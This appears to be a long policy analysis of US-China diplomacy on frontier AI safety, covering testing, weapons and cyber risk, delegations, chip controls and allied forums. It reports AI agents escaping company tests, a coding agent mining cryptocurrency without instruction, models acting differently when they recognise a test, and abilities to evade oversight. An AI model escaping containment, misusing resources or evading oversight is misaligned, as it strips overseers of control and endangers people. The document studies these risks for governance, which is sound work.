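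Asia Society analysts think nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may be the most workable early subject for US-China talks, since neither government wants others to acquire them. Both sides already have relevant work to draw on. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models under Top Secret conditions for help with nuclear and radiological weapons, according to Asia Society. They and Anthropic also developed software that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and the method is available to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. China's AI safety framework, updated in September 2025, lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse.

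A test's questions are its most valuable part but also the most dangerous to share. Singer would bar either side from explaining how it gets models to reveal sensitive data, or sharing specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. Experts could still agree that every test should cover planning, obtaining materials, production and delivery. Each country would then write its own questions and keep them secret.

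Cyber defence is urgent but much harder to discuss. Xiao Qian names cyber defence and biological risk as the two areas that deserve particular attention. But each country spies on the other's networks, and a spy agency that learns of an unpatched flaw may exploit it before it is repaired. The June 2026 US order on frontier models also provides for secret cyber tests, because a published threshold could reveal American methods of attack and defence. Bessent himself told CNBC in November that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to Reuters. A routine for reporting flaws to each other would therefore have to start with those that already have a fix, or with software that both countries need to repair quickly.

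On loss of control, experts can discuss tests and containment without describing their best models. At the Brookings event in October, Sheehan proposed comparing methods for testing systems that may behave differently when they recognise a test, according to China Daily. He also wanted experts to discuss how to ensure that sandboxes, the sealed environments for such tests, contain the model. Guest and Williams consider it fairly safe to share technical details of tests for abilities that would help a model evade oversight.

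They also recommend research on how AI systems behave when they interact. Such interactions can cause failures, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. One country may be unable to prevent these failures alone because the systems can have different owners. The research is about what happens between systems, so it is less likely to make any one of them more capable, though techniques that depend on a particular system's details could still reveal something about it.

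Testing models before release is the best first topic for the talks. Bessent and Xiao have both raised it, and sharing even simple facts about test methods would help. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 3% of attempts. A tester who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing no failures (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 1,000 attempts, that chance is almost zero. Two laboratories could therefore both report "no failures" based on very different amounts of evidence. Each could say how many attempts it made without revealing its prompts.

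The two countries could then test the same open model separately and compare their findings. If the Americans found dangerous answers in 2% of attempts and the Chinese in 12%, the experts would have to work out whether the difference came from the questions, the scoring or the computing power they allowed the model. They would learn how far to trust each other's results without having to reveal anything about a closed model. Each side would keep its best prompts secret, so the comparison would not show how well either can test for the most dangerous abilities.

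### Finance officials or security officials?

Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue because it grew out of the trade talks they already ran. The main argument for leaving Treasury in charge is Bessent's access to Trump. He also has a long-standing interest in AI, according to Asia Society. A newspaper profile of Bessent, mentioned by Kelly and colleagues, described a standing effort within the administration to monitor AI risks, from catastrophic misuse to runaway systems. Treasury has its own reason to worry about misuse, because AI-enabled attacks could hit many banks at once. It may even help that Treasury does not test models, since several other agencies are competing to control that work.

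He Lifeng has the rank and influence to be a suitable counterpart. He oversees finance and trade, and his network has influence in the state planning agency, which has gained a larger role in AI policy. But the Asia Society analysts warn that China's trade and foreign ministries cannot direct its military and security agencies, whoever represents them in the talks.

Treasury's biggest weakness is its lack of AI expertise. It has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy, and Bessent's small staff must coordinate many agencies that want to be involved. Treasury needs experts from the Commerce Department, whose CAISI has the government's largest group of model testers. But Commerce also writes the chip restrictions that China objects to, and in November Bessent had to play down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over them.

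Trade may also crowd AI out of the talks, especially when negotiators have little time. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides may want to start with something easy so they can show more results.

Security officials would bring different problems. The National Security Agency has more expertise and influence than most rival agencies, but it also breaks into foreign computer networks, so Chinese experts would hardly speak freely to its staff, who could say very little themselves. The Office of the National Cyber Director is built mainly for defending networks, so it is poorly suited to talks about biological weapons or loss of control. The State Department's arms control bureau is the obvious choice for questions of strategic stability, but the Asia Society analysts doubt that an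 arms-control framework would suit talks about testing and releasing commercial models.

US and Chinese defence officials already hold their own meetings. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and one on safety at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Military AI would fit better in those meetings than in talks run by a finance ministry. But the two militaries' memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly, partly because US officials disagree about it.

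Treasury should probably keep the political lead but hand the technical work to a standing group that sets its own meeting schedule. Bessent and He could agree in advance that the group will keep meeting even if the tariff talks break down. This arrangement would preserve their access to the two presidents and make the experts less dependent on the trade negotiations.

### Which technical experts?

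Analysts differ on what was wrong with the delegations at the 2024 Geneva talks. MacCarthy, Schonander and Singer say that the United States sent technical experts while China sent diplomats. The Asia Society analysts think both delegations lacked technical capacity and authority over frontier models. Both can be true, because the leaders of the American delegation knew technology policy but did not run an office that tests models. Matching the two delegations' expertise would help, but only if both include people who have tested models themselves.

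For the United States, that means CAISI, with nuclear specialists from the Energy Department for sessions on weapons. CAISI's testing agreements with developers are voluntary, and it cannot stop them from releasing a model. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Chinese experts could reasonably wonder whether an understanding with CAISI would last.

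China has no similar office. Its nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, although several members do. Of the institutes that could take part in talks, the Shanghai AI Laboratory is an obvious candidate. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is another, but its participation would be awkward because the US government put it on a trade blacklist in 2025. Neither institute has the authority of the Cyberspace Administration, with which developers must register generative AI services and undergo security assessments. A Chinese team could therefore include researchers from Shanghai and an official from that agency. The Asia Society analysts will also watch whether Zeng Yi, a respected safety researcher in Beijing, is included, as a sign of how China means to approach the talks.

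### Should companies join?

SCSP's 2023 plan included companies through track 1.5 talks, and the argument for including them is stronger now that agents have escaped from company tests. Government officials can describe such an escape, but they need the engineers who built the test to explain why it failed. Singer wants Washington to work closely with frontier developers, partly so that officials do not accidentally reveal trade secrets or national security information. Developers could advise officials on this before a meeting without attending it.

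Companies would bring their own interests to the talks. A developer of closed models could present open models as the main danger, while a developer of open models could resist any test that delays a release. American companies that accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models would be in the room with those rivals. Guest and Williams add that developers may worry about their employees revealing what the company has achieved internally.

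Track 1.5 would work best as short technical sessions attached to the official talks. Engineers from an American and a Chinese developer could each explain how a publicly known escape happened, and independent researchers could question them. Officials would decide beforehand what the engineers could discuss, then meet alone to consider any commitments. Companies should not help decide which of their own models need testing.

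### What has track 2 contributed?

Xiao and colleagues count 14 rounds of the track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University by June 2026. The dialogue produced project reports from each side and three reports on terminology. Shared definitions matter because officials who use words such as "incident" or "control" differently can sign the same sentence and expect different things. Brookings also published a report in 2026 on a common understanding of the AI risks from non-state actors, the subject Bessent raised first that May.

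MacCarthy and Schonander credit these talks with helping to prepare the Geneva meeting, but much of the evidence for the dialogue's influence comes from the institutions that ran it or from writers they publish. The reports are solid evidence of what the experts agreed on, but not that any official changed a policy because of them.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China and Western countries. They issued statements at Ditchley Park in England in 2023, and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. Under the red lines in the Beijing statement, AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own or deceive their developers. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists. The statement shows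 that prominent scientists in China and the West see the same dangers, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has adopted its list.

Organisers can use the 2024 IAPS paper's list of lower-risk topics to plan a meeting. The paper also recommends asking Chinese experts for safety practices that Western experts have missed, but the survey behind many of its examples seems to have included only experts from Western institutions.

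During a single unofficial visit lasting six days, Kelly and colleagues spoke at two conferences, met privately with researchers, officials and company representatives, and concluded that there was a basis for structured talks. They reported no joint text with their Chinese hosts, so outsiders have only the visitors' impression of how well their arguments were received.

Unofficial experts cannot commit a government, open a classified file or order a company to run a test. People who travel to discuss AI safety also tend to care about it already, so agreement among them is weak evidence of what China's armed forces or the US intelligence agencies think. Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed at the October event that official talks matter because they show that China's leaders approve of the discussion. According to Asia Society, US officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously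 with China's AI safety researchers even when both attended the same international meetings. Track 2 experts can draft a good test, but until those officials take part, nobody with authority over American models will be there to adopt it.

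## Is there enough common interest for the talks to matter?

Proposals for an agenda assume that the US and Chinese governments want some of the same things. Both say that people must keep control of AI and that terrorists must not get dangerous models. Sceptics reply that each government fears the other more than it fears the technology, and will act on that fear when the two conflict.

### The sceptics' case

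Leaders on both sides have made statements that support the sceptics. On 14 September 2026 Trump dismissed calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. A day earlier Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, had published an essay on the dangers of AI. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that he accused "hostile forces" of using AI to spread political rumours and warned that certain countries could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. He did not mention talks with the United States.

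A hypothetical example shows how fear of falling behind a rival can lead a government to race despite the risk. Suppose that racing ahead gives a country a 3% chance of a catastrophic accident and slowing down cuts this to 1%, but slowing down alone raises its chance of falling behind from 20% to 50%. A government that considers falling behind a tenth as bad as a catastrophe gains 0.02 from slowing down alone (0.03 − 0.01) but loses 0.03 (0.1 × 0.30), so it races. One that considers falling behind only a twentieth as bad loses 0.015, so it slows down even if its rival doesn't. If both countries slow down together, neither becomes more likely to fall behind, and each gets the full gain of 0.02.

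The sceptics are therefore probably right about what most governments would do on their own. But a government can fear its rival and still want an agreement with it, as long as it can check that the rival is complying.

Agreements about software are hard to verify. Lonergan points out that neither the dialogue nor the incident channel has any mechanism for verification or enforcement. Despite a promise not to let a model improve itself, a company could continue that work on its own computers under another name. Even a promise to stop copying a rival's models would be difficult to police. US agencies say Chinese companies spread their requests across many model providers and cloud platforms so that nobody sees the whole operation, according to the Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*.

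Either side could also use the talks to gather information. American officials allege that China sends spies to track 2 meetings, and some former American officials value official talks for a similar reason. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, as saying that talking shows Washington where China is going with AI. She asked whether the United States wanted to lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials who read that would have good reason to restrict their delegates to prepared statements. Seth Center, who led the American side in Geneva in 2024, complains that Chinese delegates behave this way.

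The objection that a government could use the talks to stall is weaker. Stalling works only if the other side holds back during the talks, and nothing the two countries agreed in September limits what either may build. Washington has held back somewhat on trade. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September that the administration had not sanctioned Chinese companies found to have copied American models, but the article linked this caution to China's control of rare earths rather than to the AI talks.

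The September summit was a small test of the sceptics' predictions. Beforehand, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University expected little beyond a statement of principles and thought that more "might also need some accident or crisis". The two governments went further than he expected, agreeing on a dialogue and a warning channel. But they did not create the joint working group that American officials had wanted most, which would have given technical experts authority to negotiate.

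### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The United States and China have made promises about their conduct online before. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets and other business information to benefit its own companies. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline for unresolved cases.

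The promise did not cover spying for national security, so it would have allowed the theft of personnel records on some 21.5 million people from a US government agency. American officials had discovered that theft earlier that year and blamed it on China.

The security company FireEye published the best-known measurement in June 2016. It had followed 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, and found that their successful break-ins had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Attacks on some commercial targets also continued. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported attempts to break into US technology and drug companies that started the day after the announcement.

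These figures cover only the intrusions the companies detected, so better concealment could explain part of the decline. By late 2018 American officials had stopped defending the agreement. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said in November that China was well outside its terms, and in December US prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

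Analysts disagree about what caused the decline. Some credit American pressure. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, just as the numbers began to fall, and was preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. Others credit Chinese politics. Xi was fighting corruption in the armed forces, where some hackers worked for private profit, and at the end of 2015 he began a reorganisation that put military hackers under a new command. If that was the main cause, Xi already wanted to do what he promised Obama. Still others believe much of the hacking passed to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were better at avoiding detection.

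The dates don't settle the argument, because an early decline fits both American pressure and Chinese reform, and the later revival coincided with both a trade war and the ministry's growing role. The agreement can hardly have caused a decline that was already well under way, though it may have prolonged it. In the agreement, China also accepted for the first time the American distinction between spying for security and stealing for profit. G20 leaders endorsed the same rule two months later.

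The 2015 precedent is somewhat discouraging for limits on AI development. Washington could threaten sanctions for a specific act, and the victims could find traces of it in their own networks. If a laboratory broke a promise about how it trained a model, there might be no victim to notice. The precedent is more encouraging for a promise about intrusions by AI agents, because the owner of the computers can at least see that something has entered them.

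### What both governments could lose

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the warning channel rests on shared vulnerabilities rather than strategic trust. A criminal gang with a powerful hacking model could attack hospitals in Chengdu as easily as in Chicago, and a runaway agent could damage computers in either country.

China's leaders have domestic reasons to take these risks seriously. Alibaba disclosed in 2025 that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without being told to. In March 2026 Chinese authorities warned about data leaks from a popular AI agent and barred state employees from using it. That September, American researchers revealed a hacking tool that could take over millions of accounts on WeChat, the messaging service most of China uses. After OpenAI's agents escaped from their test, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss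 of control".

A limited deal can work if each side prefers it to having no deal on that one subject. The two countries can compete over chips and still tell each other about a runaway AI agent. Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks such a deal would do little to reduce the competition, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. He is probably right, but the warnings would be useful even if the two countries remained rivals.

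However, cooperation would burden the two countries unequally. To keep dangerous models from criminals, governments would have to restrict who can obtain them. This would hurt Chinese companies more, because they compete largely by making their models cheap and open. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) compares the prices of two leading models. DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output from its V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. Preventing models from escaping would burden both countries' laboratories similarly, so loss of control is the more promising of the two subjects.

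### Chinese statements and Chinese rules

Xi said in his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction.

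MIRI's collection includes a 2023 statement by China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, who compared uncontrolled AI to a runaway horse and said that people must be able to press "the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called reckless competition between countries a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Some Chinese scientists have gone further. Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, and Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

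These quotations show that concern about catastrophe has reached the top of the Chinese government, but they are weaker evidence of what Beijing would give up. MIRI set out to collect encouraging statements and left out officials such as Chen who describe America as the danger. The scientists speak only for themselves, and most of the official statements ask for a worldwide framework, often under the United Nations, which China also wants for other reasons. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, was more specific. He told state media that developers should not let models improve themselves continuously without human involvement. Following this advice would require a laboratory to give up something useful.

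China's official risk frameworks carry more weight than speeches but less than law. The AI safety framework of September 2025, for example, covers loss of control as well as weapons misuse. Companies can learn from it which risks worry the state, and regulators may later turn parts of it into rules, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

China's binding rules for AI companies focus mainly on what the public sees. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to people in China must keep banned content out of it. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks to test for, most of them concerning political content, discrimination or people's rights. The 2023 measures do not apply to models that a company develops but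 does not offer to the public. A Chinese laboratory would therefore not need approval under them to run a test like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from, though ordinary laws against hacking would still apply.

The US federal government binds its developers even less. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. California's reporting law is stricter, but the US government cannot offer China a state law as a national commitment. Each government could therefore reasonably ask the other to turn its promises into domestic rules before it asks for anything in a treaty.

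### Chips, copying and containment

Chip controls are the oldest dispute in the talks, and American policy on them has both tightened and loosened. In December 2025 Trump agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*. The article defends looser controls on the grounds that the US has to weigh a technical advantage against its other interests, including dominance of the world chip market. As the title suggests, that argument is much weaker if decisive advances in AI are close.

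China has largely avoided buying the H200 so that its own chip industry can grow. The Commerce Department's November 2026 restrictions targeted Chinese companies that use advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. That same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Chinese negotiators can therefore hope that Trump will relax the controls and fear that his officials will tighten them further.

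Jiang says that if Washington wants cooperation on AI, Beijing would like it to remove "containment measures" such as export controls and trade blacklists. But an adviser to the Chinese government has said Beijing may no longer need to link the talks to chips, because Chinese laboratories have released so many impressive models since April 2026. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new restrictions, which supports the adviser's view.

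The dispute over copying is newer. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objected that the companies had got around access restrictions and broken American developers' terms of use, partly by sharing bulk-bought subscriptions among their staff. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that Anthropic said parties linked to Alibaba had tried to copy Claude's abilities in 151 million exchanges.

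China's commerce ministry answered that companies everywhere use distillation, including American ones that have learned from Chinese models. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry accused US security agencies of intervening on behalf of private companies. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, but said in the same statement that China was still willing to hold government talks on AI.

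On the day of the accusation, Bessent told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Bessent was due to open the AI talks with He Lifeng less than two weeks later.

The two governments may still have a common interest in this dispute. Merchants on the Chinese shopping site Taobao sell access to Claude through services that pass users' questions to overseas servers. Anthropic has said that people from China's armed forces and defence companies entered weapons plans and surveillance data into its model. Chinese regulators have begun to look at such leaks. If they closed the resale services to protect Chinese secrets, they would also make copying harder, without either government having to admit that the other was right.

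Beijing's deeper suspicion is that Americans use safety as a cover for containment. When Amodei called in September for a slower pace of development, Global Times described his essay as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had made that reading easy by also urging Washington to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment and to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". A measure can reduce danger and hold back a rival at the same time, but Chinese officials could judge American intentions by whether Washington would accept the same rule for its own companies. A requirement to test models before release would meet that standard if it applied in both countries, but a ban on selling chips to China would not.

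### Guardrails, limits or a lead

People who support some form of diplomacy disagree about its goal. Some want guardrails while both countries keep racing, some want a negotiated limit on development, and others want a secure American lead before any serious bargaining.

Guardrails are the goal closest to what both governments want. The Trump administration wants warnings of incidents and better testing but refuses to slow down. China wants monitoring, early warning and human control, preferably under the United Nations, and its state media dismiss a slowdown as a trick. According to the Chinese account of the September summit, which Lonergan quotes, the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Neither government has offered to build less, so guardrails are the only goal that could produce results soon, but they may not be enough if models are improving faster than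 anyone can learn to control them.

Sam Altman said in September that a US-China deal on AI should not be hard and would be "like a one-page document". One page could hold a promise, but not the checks needed to make it credible. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree. From this, Fudan University concludes that both the United States and China would have to take part. Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

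*Promethean Rivalry* (April 2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case for putting the American lead first. CNAS argues that near-equality with an uncooperative China would start a race to the bottom on safety, so the United States should extend its advantage as far as it can. It considers China's weak safety culture the greatest source of catastrophic risk, a view that became harder to defend after the summer of 2026, when the most serious known escape came from an American laboratory. Despite favoring an American lead, CNAS rates catastrophic risk as the most promising of four areas for cooperation, though only "medium-low", and recommends continuing to work on nuclear command and AI safety.

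Amodei combines parts of all three positions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons for slowing down. AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face showed him what a stronger swarm of agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet. His plan has three steps:

- outside evaluators work inside each company with access like that of employees;
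- companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where competition law gets in the way;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", welcomed the incident channel and again asked Washington to maintain export controls. His company would gain from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it. He says that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world but, as Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?*, he does not show how a modest advantage in models would turn into domination, or how China would react to an overwhelming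 American advantage.

To consider how much the United States could slow down without losing its lead, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which alone should put the US laboratories about 13 months ahead. Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 months by copying, which leaves a lead close to the one researchers observe.

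Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power is worth about 3.25 months (13 / 4). If copying continues to be worth 6.5 months, the American lead shrinks roughly as follows.

| Computing power that US laboratories give up | US advantage | Lead without copying | Lead with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months |
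| Three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | None |

American laboratories could thus make a large but limited cut and stay ahead. The estimates are uncertain, and the value of copying American models would probably change too. ChinaTalk expects Chinese developers to slow down somewhat if they have fewer new ones to learn from. It therefore concludes that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with China in order to regulate.

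ChinaTalk is most optimistic about delaying the release of finished models, which might not reduce the American lead at all. But a delay would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, because a model kept in the laboratory for another six months can still escape. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test inside the company.

### Evidence that would favour one view

Chinese models released over the next year will show how much China's progress depends on copying. Anthropic reports early signs that its new defences have cut the data that copiers can collect by 90–99%. If Chinese laboratories fall further behind, the United States can slow down alone without much risk and has less need for a negotiated limit. If they keep pace, slowing down without China would be riskier, and Washington would have more reason to bargain.

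A limit would look more realistic if someone showed that outsiders can check it. The evaluators now working inside American companies are an early test of this. If people with office passes and company laptops cannot tell whether a laboratory is keeping a promise about its training, foreign inspectors will not be able to either. On the Chinese side, a binding rule for models that companies use only internally would do more than another speech to make a limit look realistic.

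Guardrails would gain support if one government reported an embarrassing incident before the other discovered it, or if the dialogue kept meeting after a serious trade dispute. They would lose support if agents kept escaping from companies that had followed the agreed testing practices, which would suggest that the pace of development is itself the problem.

Supporters of a lead-first policy need evidence that China offers more as it falls further behind, and so far there is little. China has usually avoided bilateral negotiations in fields where it believed it was behind, and the first hint that it might drop its demands about chips came after its own models had improved.

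## What would a forum of like-minded nations do?

The United States and its allies can test models, compare results and set rules for their own companies without Beijing's consent. SCSP's 2023 plan proposed a working-level forum for like-minded nations to do this work and help them sell AI to the rest of the world. Nobody has created the forum, but the G7, a network of government testing institutes and several American trade programmes now do parts of its work.

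### Safety and sales in one forum

Many of SCSP's aims for the forum were commercial. Members would do research together, beginning with exchanges in science and engineering. The State and Commerce departments would introduce developers to investors from the G7 and its partners to help turn research into products. The group would then help poorer countries adopt those products by financing digital infrastructure, training people and advising governments on rules. SCSP's precedent was Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme in which the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology and help in using it safely.

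A new G7 body under the Hiroshima AI Process would have taken on the safety work. Its members would agree on standards for the data that developers feed into models, and on common rules for "high-consequence" uses in critical infrastructure, policing, national security and elections. Experts from the member countries would decide when someone had broken the rules and what the consequences should be. Members would also explore a small-group scheme to monitor developers and verify that they complied.

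These high-consequence uses only partly overlap with the highest-consequence risks. A rule about use applies to whoever uses AI to run a power grid or a police force. It would probably not apply to a laboratory whose agents escape during a test, because the model is not yet in use. SCSP left loss of control mainly to its leaders' forum.

Governments would find the expert group the hardest part to accept. Most frontier developers in the member countries are American, so foreign experts would spend much of their time judging American companies. SCSP did not explain who would appoint the experts or what penalties they could impose. It also suggested a less demanding use for the rules, as red lines for when members should act against hostile outsiders. It compared these red lines to the Tallinn Manual, in which legal experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations. Such red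 lines might deter a hostile state but would do little about mistakes in the members' own laboratories.

### The Hiroshima reports

In October 2023 the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The nearest thing to SCSP's monitoring scheme is OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire that opened in February 2025. Organisations describe how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, according to OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and 25 had reported by May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Countries outside the G7 can support the Hiroshima process through a Friends Group, which adopted an action plan in Tokyo in March 2026.

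Several leading American developers take part. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that pledged to join the first round. The OECD does not certify or endorse the companies it lists. Readers can compare the safeguards companies describe but cannot tell from the answers alone whether those safeguards work.

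In June 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the framework, which OECD (2026) describes as a way to help small and medium-sized firms participate. This should bring in more reports, but it will do little about the gravest risks, which come mainly from a few large developers that can already complete a long form.

### The G7 at Évian

AI safety had slipped down the G7's agenda by 2025. At that year's summit in Kananaskis, Canada, leaders prioritized AI adoption by governments and businesses, according to Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026). The next summit, held in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, began three days after the US government cut off its allies' access to two of the most capable American models.

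The US government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Allied governments then arrived at Évian wanting access restored. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with several of them at the opening dinner, according to diplomats quoted in The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*. The partners, which could be countries or companies, would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that President Emmanuel Macron argued Washington would gain too, since nobody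 would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment.

The leaders' written commitments were narrower. In the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information, "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. The statement's paragraph on frontier AI covers only one of the four gravest risks, cyberattacks, and mostly through the institutions that oversee banks. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement.

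Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes a further agreement at Évian on data sharing, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. This is closer to SCSP's plan, though a common standard does not determine what happens to a model that fails it. Bitter also notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session with the leaders, a first for the G7. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders there, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

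Washington restored much of the access within three weeks. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide on 1 July and that Anthropic was working with the government to offer Mythos to more partners abroad. The allies' access still depended on Washington, which could reverse its decision. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that European and other allied officials were frustrated at this new dependence.

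### The network of testing institutes

Government institutes that test AI models have their own group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that they founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator.

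The United States, whose member institute is CAISI, hosted that meeting. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, which houses CAISI, lists the American aims as promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering authoritarian influence. American involvement has been uneven. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three joint tests that the network has published. The United States ran the pilot with Britain and Singapore in November 2024 but took no part in the third exercise, in July 2025.

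That third exercise is the largest the network has run. The other nine members tested AI agents, mainly to learn how to run such tests. *International joint testing exercise*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes two strands of the exercise.

Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks with about 1,200 software tools, in nine languages, including Mandarin Chinese, Farsi and Kiswahili. Two other models judged whether the agents behaved safely, and people reviewed their judgements. The agents passed about 40% of the time in English. One agent passed at most 57% of the time in any language, and the other at most 35%. Even the best combinations of model and risk had pass rates of only 60–70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation. The two exercises used different models and topics,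 so the comparison suggests that models are less safe as agents, but not how much less.

The judges were also unreliable. One disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages they were too lenient. If all of the first judge's errors were lenient, an agent that behaved safely in 40% of its runs would appear safe in 63%.

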